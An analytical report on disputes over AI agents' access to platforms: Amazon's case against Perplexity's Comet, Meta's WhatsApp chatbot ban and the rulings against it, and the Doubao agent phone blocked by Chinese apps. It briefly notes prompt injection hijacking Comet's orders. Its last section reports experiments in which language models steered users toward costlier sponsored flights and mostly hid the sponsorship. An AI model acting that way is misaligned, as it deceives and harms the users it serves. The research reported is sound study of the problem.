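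| The agent reads product pages without signing in | Either | Possibly none, because public pages need no authorisation |

Only the last row depends on a different precedent. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not act "without authorization", because viewing them required no login. EFF wanted the court to decide the Amazon case on that ground too, since most of Amazon's product pages are public. The court's actual reasoning covers both agents that compare kettles and agents that buy them. EFF's ground would protect the first but not necessarily the second, because ordering requires an account.

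Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026, is a real example of the second row. It can make purchases and runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The man could give Muse the same instruction, but Meta's computers would contact Amazon. Cooley advises that agents carry a greater legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. ChatGPT Agent, which ran its browser on OpenAI's machines, would have carried the same risk.

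Meta would still have a decent defence, because Muse would be buying something its user had asked for, whereas Power Ventures used people's accounts to promote itself. But a court could easily decide that Meta, rather than its user, was entering Amazon's system.

It would be strange for so much to depend on where a browser runs. The man may not know the difference, and Amazon gets the same order either way. The distinction might encourage worse security, because a separate machine in the cloud can keep a hijacked agent away from the files on his laptop. But the distinction at least gives developers a rule they can follow when they design an agent.

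### The case for making agents identify themselves

Amazon says it needs to know when an agent is shopping so it can monitor the agent and restrict it if it misbehaves. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants know about, and to online travel agencies that sell airline tickets (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*), so it may buy whatever the user may buy.

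The comparison with food delivery isn't very close. DoorDash comes between a restaurant and its customers, while a Comet user is still Amazon's customer and pays for the purchase through his own Amazon account. But a single fault in Comet's assistant could produce thousands of wrong orders in one afternoon, whereas a human helper buys for only one household. Amazon would have to handle the returns, and it could find the cause much faster if the assistant's orders were labelled.

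Amazon's security argument is also partly right. Comet has been vulnerable to prompt injection, and if hidden text took over the Assistant, its orders would look to Amazon like those of a customer using Chrome. If the Assistant identified itself in its user-agent string, Amazon could ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase or a new delivery address. But this wouldn't stop criminals, because software can send any user-agent string, and a thief's bot would send Chrome's.

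The appeals court found both Amazon's cybersecurity concerns and its evidence about shopping quality unconvincing. Kaba complains in a letter that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't let customers add goods to a delivery already on its way. The court considered this kind of harm weak and abstract. Customers can also judge the results for themselves and stop using an assistant that buys badly.

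Amazon isn't a neutral judge of which deals are best either. EFF cites a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation, which used automated software to study Amazon's price rankings and found that they hid the best deals from many customers. The investigation is old, but it shows why someone might want to check Amazon's rankings with software that Amazon doesn't control.

On the balance of harms, Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". He said less in support of the view that customers also benefit when a shop can tell whether a visitor is a person or a program.

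Amazon wants agents to identify themselves for two reasons. A label would help it trace faults and stop fraud, and would also let it shut out every rival to Alexa for Shopping. Perplexity can't label its agent for the first purpose without risking the second. A reasonable rule would require agents to identify themselves and require shops to give a reason, such as a security failure, before blocking one. Amazon would get the information it says it needs, and Perplexity would lose its best excuse for passing its agent off as Chrome. The rule would also have to stop shops from using the label to show agents higher prices.

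### What Amazon can still do

The court lifted a ban on Perplexity, but because it was reviewing a preliminary injunction, it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. The ruling did not give Comet a right to shop at Amazon, and the court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

Amazon can still block agents by technical means. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta declined, and on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse. Amazon told customers that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". It said that Muse had not identified itself and appeared to capture and store login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords, which go into secure storage. The two accounts may be compatible, since Meta's system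 could store a password without showing it to the AI model.

Blocking Comet is harder because it runs on customers' own computers and looks like Chrome. Amazon would have to rely on other clues, such as how quickly a visitor clicks, and would sometimes block real people.

Contract law may serve Amazon better. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". According to Kaba, the rules for agents in Amazon's Conditions of Use require them to operate openly. A customer who uses an agent that doesn't may be breaking their agreement with Amazon. Amazon could presumably warn them or close their account, but it has little to gain from suing its own customers.

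The ruling also puts the man himself at more risk under the Act, since the court named him as the person who accesses Amazon's computers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article with his own comments, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. Such a claim looks weak while the man's account is open, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* that someone with permission to enter a database did not break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. He would be at greater legal risk if Amazon closed his account and he found another way in.

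A contract claim against Perplexity is less simple, because Amazon has to show that Perplexity itself accepted the Conditions of Use. The accounts Perplexity managed for Buy with Pro might help Amazon show this. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity leads customers to break their own agreements. The court expressly left open claims outside the hacking laws. Goldman mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, and Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several legal theories.

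The lawsuit is now back in the district court. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin. Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could revive the hacking claims, because the appeals court relied on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

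## WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Amazon has trouble keeping Comet out of its store, but Meta can easily remove a chatbot from WhatsApp because it operates the interface that chatbots use to reach people there. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for that interface to ban general-purpose assistants, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU have since ordered Meta to let rival assistants back in while they investigate.

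### How the chatbots got in

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, so a shop can confirm an order in a chat, for example. AI companies used it to offer their assistants as contacts. Anyone on WhatsApp could message ChatGPT at 1-800-CHATGPT without downloading another app or opening an OpenAI account.

Some providers depended on WhatsApp from the start. The Spanish company Factoría Elcano launched its assistant Luzia on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024, according to a decision by the Italian Competition Authority (2025). Poke, made by the Californian start-up Interaction, works only inside messaging apps. It connects to a user's email and calendar, so the user can reschedule a meeting or book a trip with a short message. ChatGPT became available on WhatsApp in December 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot and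 Perplexity were also available there.

Meta encouraged this, telling developers that its tools would let them build "new conversational experiences" in its messaging apps. At first it charged for the conversations, and Elcano said its monthly bill rose from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year. In November 2024 Meta made replies to users free for all businesses, explicitly including conversations with AI.

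*Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) recounts how Meta described WhatsApp's pricing to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Companies pay to send marketing, order updates and login codes. If a user writes first, the company can reply free of charge for 24 hours, and each new message from the user restarts that period. A chatbot mostly answers people who write to it, so the company running it could hold millions of conversations without paying Meta.

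### What the new terms exclude

The new terms applied to new chatbots from 15 October 2025 and to those already on WhatsApp from 15 January 2026. They ban AI providers from using the interface to offer AI as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta decides what counts as primary "in its sole discretion".

A restaurant may still use AI to take orders, because it is selling meals. OpenAI may supply the model behind the restaurant's bot, but nobody may use the chats to improve OpenAI's general models. The restaurant may use them only to adapt a model for its own use.

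WhatsApp's ban depends on what a company sells, regardless of its technology or how many messages it sends. A travel agency's bot and Poke could book the same trip in the same number of messages, but the ban would apply only to Poke.

Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp in Brazil in October 2024 and in Italy in March 2025. Users don't have to add it as a contact, because Meta put its icon on the main screen. Meta later added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an option to forward messages to Meta AI. The assistant also works in group chats, which outside assistants could not join.

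### The users who had to move

WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reports that OpenAI, when it announced its departure from WhatsApp, said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. Italy had the highest average number of users of any country. To protect business secrets, the published Italian decision gives only ranges for daily users on WhatsApp in Italy, with 50,000 to 500,000 for ChatGPT and 500,000 to a million for Meta AI. So after eight months, Meta AI had between about one and twenty times as many daily users there as ChatGPT.

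People who wanted to keep their assistant had to install the provider's app or go to its website. Meta said it would let providers send an automatic reply directing users there for three months after the ban began. Elcano warned that Luzia would lose what it had learned from its WhatsApp conversations, because the company could not transfer them.

Most people don't follow such directions. OpenAI said that only a tiny share of its weekly WhatsApp users downloaded the ChatGPT app when it urged them to, and that most of them had never used ChatGPT anywhere else. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users to an app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50–60%. This time Elcano expected 25–50% of them to follow at best, and fewer than 20% at worst.

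### Closing a platform that had been open

Dominant companies do not normally have to help their competitors. Under older EU case law, a rival that wanted access to a dominant company's infrastructure generally had to show that it could not compete without that access. This would be hard for OpenAI to show, since ChatGPT became the world's most popular chatbot before it was on WhatsApp.

The EU's Court of Justice made such claims easier in its 2025 *Android Auto* ruling. Access need not be indispensable if the owner developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, which quotes this passage, argues that Meta's new terms refuse access to such a platform.

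The Italian authority had opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's preinstallation of Meta AI in WhatsApp, which it suspected was an illegal tie. In November it added the new terms to the case as a possible refusal of access. In December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation, requiring Meta to suspend the terms immediately. It found that the terms might cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025)). Meta then exempted users with Italian phone numbers from the ban.

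In Brazil, Elcano and the maker of another assistant, Zapia, complained to CADE in November 2025. On 12 January 2026, CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend the terms or pay a fine of 250,000 reais a day. A federal court suspended that order, which allowed Meta to start applying the ban. The court reversed its decision on 3 March, and the next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order (CADE, 2026). It gave Meta five days to drop the ban and allow the chatbots it had already removed to return.

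Temporary orders are risky because the authority acts before it knows whether the company broke the law. Gomes, who wrote the tribunal's opinion, found that CADE had granted only 26 of 80 requests for them. He cites a test from Juliette Caminade's note for the OECD that weighs the expected irreparable harm of doing nothing against that of a mistaken order. If Meta eventually wins, an order will have made it carry some traffic unnecessarily. Without an order, a company like Elcano may no longer exist to benefit from a ruling against Meta. That difference favours intervening, unless the chatbots were damaging WhatsApp.

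### Meta's defence

Meta told CADE that chatbots had overloaded the system and pointed to three outages. A spokesperson said that chatbots put a strain on its systems "that they were not designed to support" (Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025)). Gomes was not persuaded because Meta gave no technical evidence linking the outages to chatbots. He also thought it illogical to let the chatbots stay for three more months if the danger was urgent.

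He added that nobody had reported damage to WhatsApp since the Italian order. This is weaker evidence, since that order was little more than two months old and protected access in only one country. The wording of the terms is a bigger problem for Meta. A company worried about overload could limit messages, but Meta's rule would remove a chatbot that hardly anyone used and let a busy customer-service bot stay.

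Meta also argues that it built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers. Gomes replied that Meta had itself invited AI companies to use the interface. Meta's decision to make AI conversations free supports his point, because it suggests that Meta had foreseen this use.

Meta has a stronger argument about money. It lets companies send replies for free because it expects them to send paid messages too, and a chatbot that only answers questions may never do so. Interaction disputes this in its own case, saying that Poke sent the kind of messages Meta charges for. Even if Meta is right, its argument justifies charging chatbot providers rather than banning them. OpenAI had offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message. The Italian authority found that neither the offer nor the request produced a result.

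Meta also argues that people can reach its rivals through apps and websites. Elcano responds that exclusion from WhatsApp matters less for Google or Microsoft, which have other products in which they can offer an assistant, than for a small company without any. In Brazil, mobile operators often don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance, so people with little data have a reason to prefer a chatbot inside WhatsApp to the same chatbot in its own app.

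Statements from Meta and OpenAI also suggest that WhatsApp is important. In April 2025, Meta told investors that people used Meta AI more in WhatsApp than in any of its other apps. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 lists "counter Meta's distribution advantage" as one purpose of being on WhatsApp.

The failed migrations are more ambiguous than Elcano and OpenAI suggest. They may show that WhatsApp is hard to replace, or that many users did not care enough about the chatbot to spend a minute installing it. The figures also come from companies that wanted the ban lifted. Gomes accepted that he needed data from the whole market to settle the question, and he said CADE could reconsider its order if the data showed that people use these assistants mainly in standalone apps. But casual users still matter to competition, because someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question in WhatsApp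 will probably ask Meta AI if it is the only one there, and may never find out whether another is better.

### A fee in place of a ban

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it planned to impose interim measures. On 4 March 2026 Meta lifted the ban and introduced a fee for general-purpose assistants. The Commission replied in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it extended its investigation to Italy, which it had left to the Italian authority (European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*).

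Meta had already announced a fee for Italy of about five euro cents per message, according to press reports cited by Gomes. The table assumes that a chatbot's provider pays this fee for every reply in a 30-day month.

| Replies per user per day | Fee per user per month | Fee per year for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €3 | €36 million |
| 5 | €7.50 | €90 million |
| 10 | €15 | €180 million |
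| 20 | €30 | €360 million |

At five replies a day, the fee comes to about $8 a month, which is what OpenAI charges for its cheapest paid plan. A free chatbot funded by advertising would have to earn €50 per thousand replies just to pay Meta, before covering its computing costs. The provider could save money by answering less often, but its product would then be worse than Meta AI. Charging Meta AI the same fee would not solve the problem, because Meta would be paying itself.

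A fee doesn't always drive a chatbot out. Luzia stayed on WhatsApp while paying over $1 million a month, although that charge was for conversations, so it didn't necessarily rise with every reply. An assistant that sends few messages and earns a lot from each, such as one that books expensive trips, could afford a per-message fee. Such a fee most hurts free assistants that people chat with at length, which are Meta AI's closest competitors. Among the companies that make them, OpenAI could afford to lose money for much longer than Elcano.

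Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. That would have done little to help a start-up, because it has to know what its users will cost after the month ends.

On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the conditions that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. It found that Meta appeared to have refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties" (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its yearly turnover, or about €15 billion on its 2024 figures. The Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the Commission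 rarely uses this power and last used it in 2019. She called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors".

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had argued in April that a small French bakery taking croissant orders on WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI" (Mobile World Live, *EU warns Meta on WhatsApp AI fee policy*). But according to Meta's account of its prices, the bakery also replies for free to customers who write first. It pays for other messages, such as advertisements, and those payments help cover everyone's free replies.

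So there is some cross-subsidy, and permanent free access for a company as large as OpenAI would be hard to defend. A fee based on Meta's cost of carrying the messages would be fairer. But working out that cost takes time, and an interim order is meant to keep competitors in the market until the authority has done so.

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. It rejects Meta's claims that chatbots do not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified removing them and that the fee restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. As of early December, the main investigation is still open, and the order lasts until that investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest. In Brazil, CADE's tribunal decided in April that the daily fine would continue until Meta proved it had fully complied (CADE's *Ata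 de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026)).

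## The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with an assistant, Doubao, that could operate other companies' apps. ZTE gave Doubao the access to the operating system that Google withholds from ChatGPT on Android phones. But within days WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps had restricted the assistant.

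Doubao was a built-in assistant in most respects, since it came with the phone and had powers that no downloaded app could get. But ByteDance makes neither phones nor the operating system, and Doubao was as much an outsider to WeChat or a bank as Comet was to Amazon.

### What ZTE let Doubao do

The Nubia M153, a prototype priced at 3,499 yuan (about $495), sold out immediately, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). In ByteDance's demonstration video, Doubao compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. It could work in Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with one another and with ByteDance.

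The owner signed in to the phone with a Doubao account and woke the assistant by saying "Doubao Doubao". A Chinese newspaper article, *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025), concludes from such details that ZTE had handed its system-level permission to ByteDance. It quotes an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint as saying that ZTE developed the underlying system and ByteDance developed the part the user interacts with.

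If a user asked for the cheapest rice cooker of a certain size, Doubao could open each shopping app, read the screen, type the search, note the prices and return to the best offer. System permission let it cross the barriers that normally separate apps, so the shops did not have to add anything to theirs. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) compares this permission to a master key that gives the agent access to everything on the screen and lets it tap as if it were the user. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said in an article from the university that he was surprised ZTE had granted this access without the developers' consent.

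ByteDance responded to early privacy complaints by saying that Doubao used high-risk permissions only with the user's authorisation and did not store what was on the screen, according to DoNews' *豆包手机助手*. Users had to start each task themselves and could interrupt it.

### Logouts, warnings and withdrawn functions

On 3 December several users reported that WeChat had logged them out after Doubao tried to run it. The reason given was "an abnormality in the login environment", according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers through their apps to switch the assistant off before continuing. By 6 December Taobao and other Alibaba apps were reportedly blocking logins from the phone too (Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025)).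 Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, also restricted the phone.

A representative of WeChat, which Tencent owns, said the company had taken no specific action and that the phone might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible because software that taps the screen by itself looks much like the software fraudsters use. According to Sacks, banks also could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

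Some customers were also alarmed. Sacks describes a video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. The video shows that information from a banking app could leave the phone, but not that ByteDance kept or used the balance.

ByteDance gave way quickly. It first disabled Doubao's ability to operate WeChat, and on 5 December it announced limits in three more areas:

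- financial apps
- collecting points and rewards that apps offer to their users
- some games

The second and third limits concern fairness more than theft. An app that pays people to check in every day gains nothing when a program checks in for them. ByteDance also called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025).

The restrictions lowered the phone's resale price. *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (让互联网飞一会儿, 2026) reports that early buyers had resold it for as much as 10,000 yuan, but the price later settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Several early users gave up the phone, but another said it could still operate less dominant apps, such as the ride-hailing service Didi.

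### What each side stood to gain

Doubao was already China's most popular AI app, with 159 million monthly users in October 2025 compared with 73 million for Tencent's Yuanbao, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Built into a phone, it could also become the place where people start an order or a booking. ByteDance could then send them to its own shopping services, so the woman who wants a rice cooker has reason to check whether Doubao looked everywhere.

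ZTE had less to lose than a leading phone maker. It shipped 65 million phones in 2012, but sales rankings now list it under "others". Larger companies were more cautious. ByteDance reportedly held talks with Honor and Samsung but reached no deal, while OPPO denies turning ByteDance down. Caixin says most phone makers did not want to give a potential competitor such deep access.

The app owners feared losing their customers' attention. Varakantham expects agents to reduce the time people spend in apps, and with it the apps' advertising income. He suggests that apps could charge agents for access or share revenue with them. A Chinese state television report, republished by 华龙网 as *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026), called it somewhat idealistic to expect apps to hand over their customer relationships, data and traffic before anyone had agreed on terms.

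Tencent was also building its own assistant, Yuanbao, and Alibaba was building Qwen. Alipay had opened a portal that let agents order food or use financial services in its app. By July 2026 Chinese media were reporting that Apple would use Qwen in its AI features and that Honor was about to announce a partnership with Alibaba, probably on an operating system for agents. If those reports are right, Alibaba wanted a place for Qwen much like the one Doubao had on the Nubia. Keeping Doubao out of Taobao protected Alibaba's shopping business and made a competing assistant less useful.

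Tencent's record suggests it wasn't objecting only to ByteDance. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over an Honor phone that suggested restaurants based on people's WeChat conversations. Shortly before the Nubia came out, users said WeChat might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls. Tencent may sincerely worry about private messages, but it also benefits whenever people have to open WeChat themselves.

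The banks' objection is easier to believe because they don't sell a rival to Doubao and may have to deal with the consequences when money goes missing.

### The user's permission and the app's

Both sides agree that an assistant needs the user's permission, but they disagree about whether it also needs the app's. Chinese lawyers and companies call the requirement for both "double authorisation". *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨, 2026) traces this requirement to an industry guideline of December 2025. Under the guideline, an agent should get consent from both the user and the app, identify itself and work through standardised interfaces.

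Without such a rule, a developer's power to keep an assistant out of its app depends largely on how the assistant reaches the app. Structured integration works only if the developer sets it up, while screen automation works unless the developer blocks it. ByteDance has since tried two other arrangements, in which the phone requests or follows the developer's decision.

| Arrangement | If the developer does nothing | How the developer refuses |
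|---|---|---|
| Structured integration | The assistant cannot act in the app | By not offering any actions |
| Screen automation without an agreement, as in December 2025 | The assistant can operate the app | By detecting and blocking it |
| Screen automation with prior consent, from 14 September to 14 October 2026 | The assistant leaves the app alone | By withholding consent |
| Screen automation unless the app objects, since 14 October 2026 | ByteDance may open the app to the assistant | By sending ByteDance a form or an email |

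On 24 September 2026, people with ByteDance and ZTE's second phone began to report that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was kicking them out. Some got a one-minute ban for using "third-party" tools. 虎嗅网's *“全球首款AI智能体手机”玩不了《王者荣耀》* (2026) reports that a newspaper reporter got the same ban while playing by hand with screen automation switched off. The article infers that the game's anti-cheating system reacts to what a phone can do, even if the phone hasn't done it. A person familiar with the matter said the game's rules had not changed, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If the inference is correct, this crude form of detection shut people out of a game because of an assistant they weren't using.

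*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that several lawyers at a Fudan University seminar argued that the user's permission should normally be enough. Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar, regards today's agents as tools that carry out the user's wishes. Qu Ran, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, said that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing products as well as buying one. 宁 writes that the participants broadly agreed that apps should not demand a second permission for everyday errands, although payments might need extra protection.

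*AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则，AI智能体操作手机不需要平台“二次点头”* (言, 2026) cites the American ruling for Perplexity as evidence that the world is rejecting platforms' vetoes over AI agents. That reads too much into the ruling, which left Amazon free to block Comet by technical means.

The user's permission has limits too, because her WeChat chats also contain other people's messages and she may not know what she has allowed. Sacks cites a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, which found that the agents could read everything on the screen and act without notifying the user. Some phones left the permission on after the task ended.

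A general right for apps to refuse has a different drawback, because Taobao could use it to stop anyone's assistant from comparing its prices. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at the seminar, suggested dividing tasks by risk. An agent could look up information or book a ticket, but the user would carry out or separately confirm anything that disposes of assets. That would address most of the banks' concerns without letting shops block price comparison, but it would not settle who may read a group chat.

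### The second phone and the refusal list

The second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026, starting at 5,999 yuan. A former ByteDance employee put the first production run at about 300,000 to 500,000 phones. This time ByteDance offered screen automation only as a test feature and published rules for it, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP).

Under SAEP, a developer can block the assistant from the whole app or forbid particular actions, such as taking screenshots, deleting content or collecting rewards. Before the assistant acts, the phone checks the agent's identity, its own security rules, the app's declaration and the user's permission. The operating system enforces the result and keeps a record, so a refusal doesn't depend only on Doubao complying with it, as 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) explains.

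For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those of other companies that had agreed. Since 14 October, ByteDance has been letting it operate other apps in stages, according to risk, unless their developers object (东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026)). Developers can refuse at any time, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. By the end of 14 October, 155 apps were on the list of refusals.

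| Owner | Apps | Examples or type of service |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings, the assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the assistant Qwen |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | Short videos, the AI video tool Kling |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Food delivery and local services |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Home security |
| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Didi, the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, banks, the three largest telecom operators |

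Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that the list does not give the companies' reasons. Concern about fraud may explain the banks' refusals, but it is a less obvious explanation for those of DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao. Didi's refusal must have been inconvenient for ByteDance, whose launch video showed a user asking Doubao to call a car to the office.

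Even before the list came out, some buyers complained that too many common apps did not work (罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*). The woman looking for a rice cooker is also worse off than the first demonstration suggested, because Doubao can no longer search Taobao or Pinduoduo on screen. It can still operate ByteDance's own apps, so the refusals give it more reason to send her to ByteDance's services and fewer alternatives to doing so.

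The state television report compares SAEP to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website search engines should not visit. Like SAEP, robots.txt allows access unless the site objects, and it helped to end an early conflict between websites and search engines. But a search engine usually sends visitors to the sites it reads, whereas Doubao may save its user from visiting an app at all, so app owners have more reason to object than website owners do.

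杨 objects that SAEP puts the work of refusing on thousands of developers who never asked to take part. Xiaomi relies mainly on structured integration, which avoids this problem but requires developers to build connections for its assistant. Small companies may not bother, so an assistant that waits for every app's consent could end up working only with big companies' apps. SAEP's default of treating silence as consent is more useful for small apps that nobody has connected yet, but less suitable for banks and messaging services.

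### What Chinese rules and courts require

ByteDance's default is hard to reconcile with double authorisation, because a developer who has never heard of SAEP has not agreed to anything. But the December 2025 guideline is an industry document, and official policy has so far been more general. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the internet regulator, jointly issued guidance that calls for managing agents' permissions and controlling their behaviour. In August the payment industry's association introduced a voluntary pact on agents, and work began on a mandatory national standard, which could determine whether a developer's silence counts as permission.

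On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard what 杨 describes as the first unfair competition case over an AI agent, and it immediately granted an injunction. 杨 interprets this as judicial recognition of double authorisation and warns that agents which operate apps without consent may face similar orders. But the injunction is provisional, so it supports a general rule less strongly than a final judgment would.

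Chinese law may also limit the apps' freedom to block agents. Zhai argued at Fudan that a dominant platform that shuts out agents without good reason could be abusing its position, and that the ban on "malicious incompatibility" in China's unfair competition law might apply as well. Another lawyer there, Jiang Guoqiang, pointed out that dominance is difficult to prove in a Chinese court. As of early December 2026, neither Tencent nor Alibaba appears to have announced an agreement that would let Doubao operate its main apps.

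## Experiments on whom assistants favour

When Doubao recommends a rice cooker, its user can't tell whether ByteDance's interests affected the choice. An invented example shows how they could. Suppose an assistant gives each cooker a score of

u + w·c

and picks the one with the highest score. Here u is the cooker's benefit to the user, c is what the seller pays the assistant's provider, and w is the weight the assistant puts on that payment. Cooker A has u = 30 and c = 0, while cooker B has u = 22 and c = 10.

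| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22 | A | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 27 | A | 0 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | Either | 0 or 8 |
| 1 | 30 | 32 | B | 8 |

B wins once w exceeds 0.8, and the user then loses 8. At w = 0.5 the provider still has a conflict of interest, but this user loses nothing because A is so much better. If B's benefit were 26 instead of 22, B would win at w = 0.5 and the user would lose 4. A small weight therefore changes only close decisions, where the user loses little each time and is unlikely to notice.

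In this example the payment affects the ranking, but a provider could sell more of B without changing it. Its assistant could leave A out (omission) or describe A without enthusiasm (framing). It could also ask the user only about features on which B does better, and so underestimate what A is worth to her (questions). Someone who checked only the formula would miss all of these, because w would be zero.

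### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models handle conflicts between a company's interests and a user's. Each model acted as the booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The site's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything, encouraged the model to prioritise those airlines but didn't order it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline would not distort the results.

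Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

Although the travel site asked the models for favouritism, the request was mild and they responded to it very differently, so they had room to put the user first. The results show what happens when a company asks for favouritism, but they don't measure how many companies ask. All these models have newer successors, so the differences between their rates are more informative than any single rate.

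Models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose jobs suggested they were well off, and 48.6% of the time to poorer users. Richer users can more easily afford the higher price, but they get no benefit from paying it.

Wu and colleagues then told the models the exact commission and the user's wealth, and fitted a formula much like the one for the rice cookers:

chance of recommending the sponsor = σ(α + β·ΔU + γ·ΔR)

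ΔU is the change in the user's benefit if she takes the sponsored flight, measured as the price difference divided by her wealth. ΔR is the commission, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights β and γ show how strongly a model responds to the user's benefit and to the company's revenue, and α measures its tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either.

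Most models had a moderate to high α and took some account of the user's wealth, but they responded weakly and inconsistently to the commission. They behaved more like an assistant that adds a fixed bonus to anything labelled a sponsor than like the one in the invented example, which weighs each payment. A fixed bonus can be worse for users, because a sponsor that pays very little can harm them as much as one that pays a lot.

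In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the more expensive sponsored flight in 81–94% of trials, depending on the settings, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of its replies. Since the sponsors were chosen at random, an honest comparison would favour the sponsored flight at most half the time.

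When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

### The same tests on twelve models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models from the original study, with 100 trials per model in each test. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53%.

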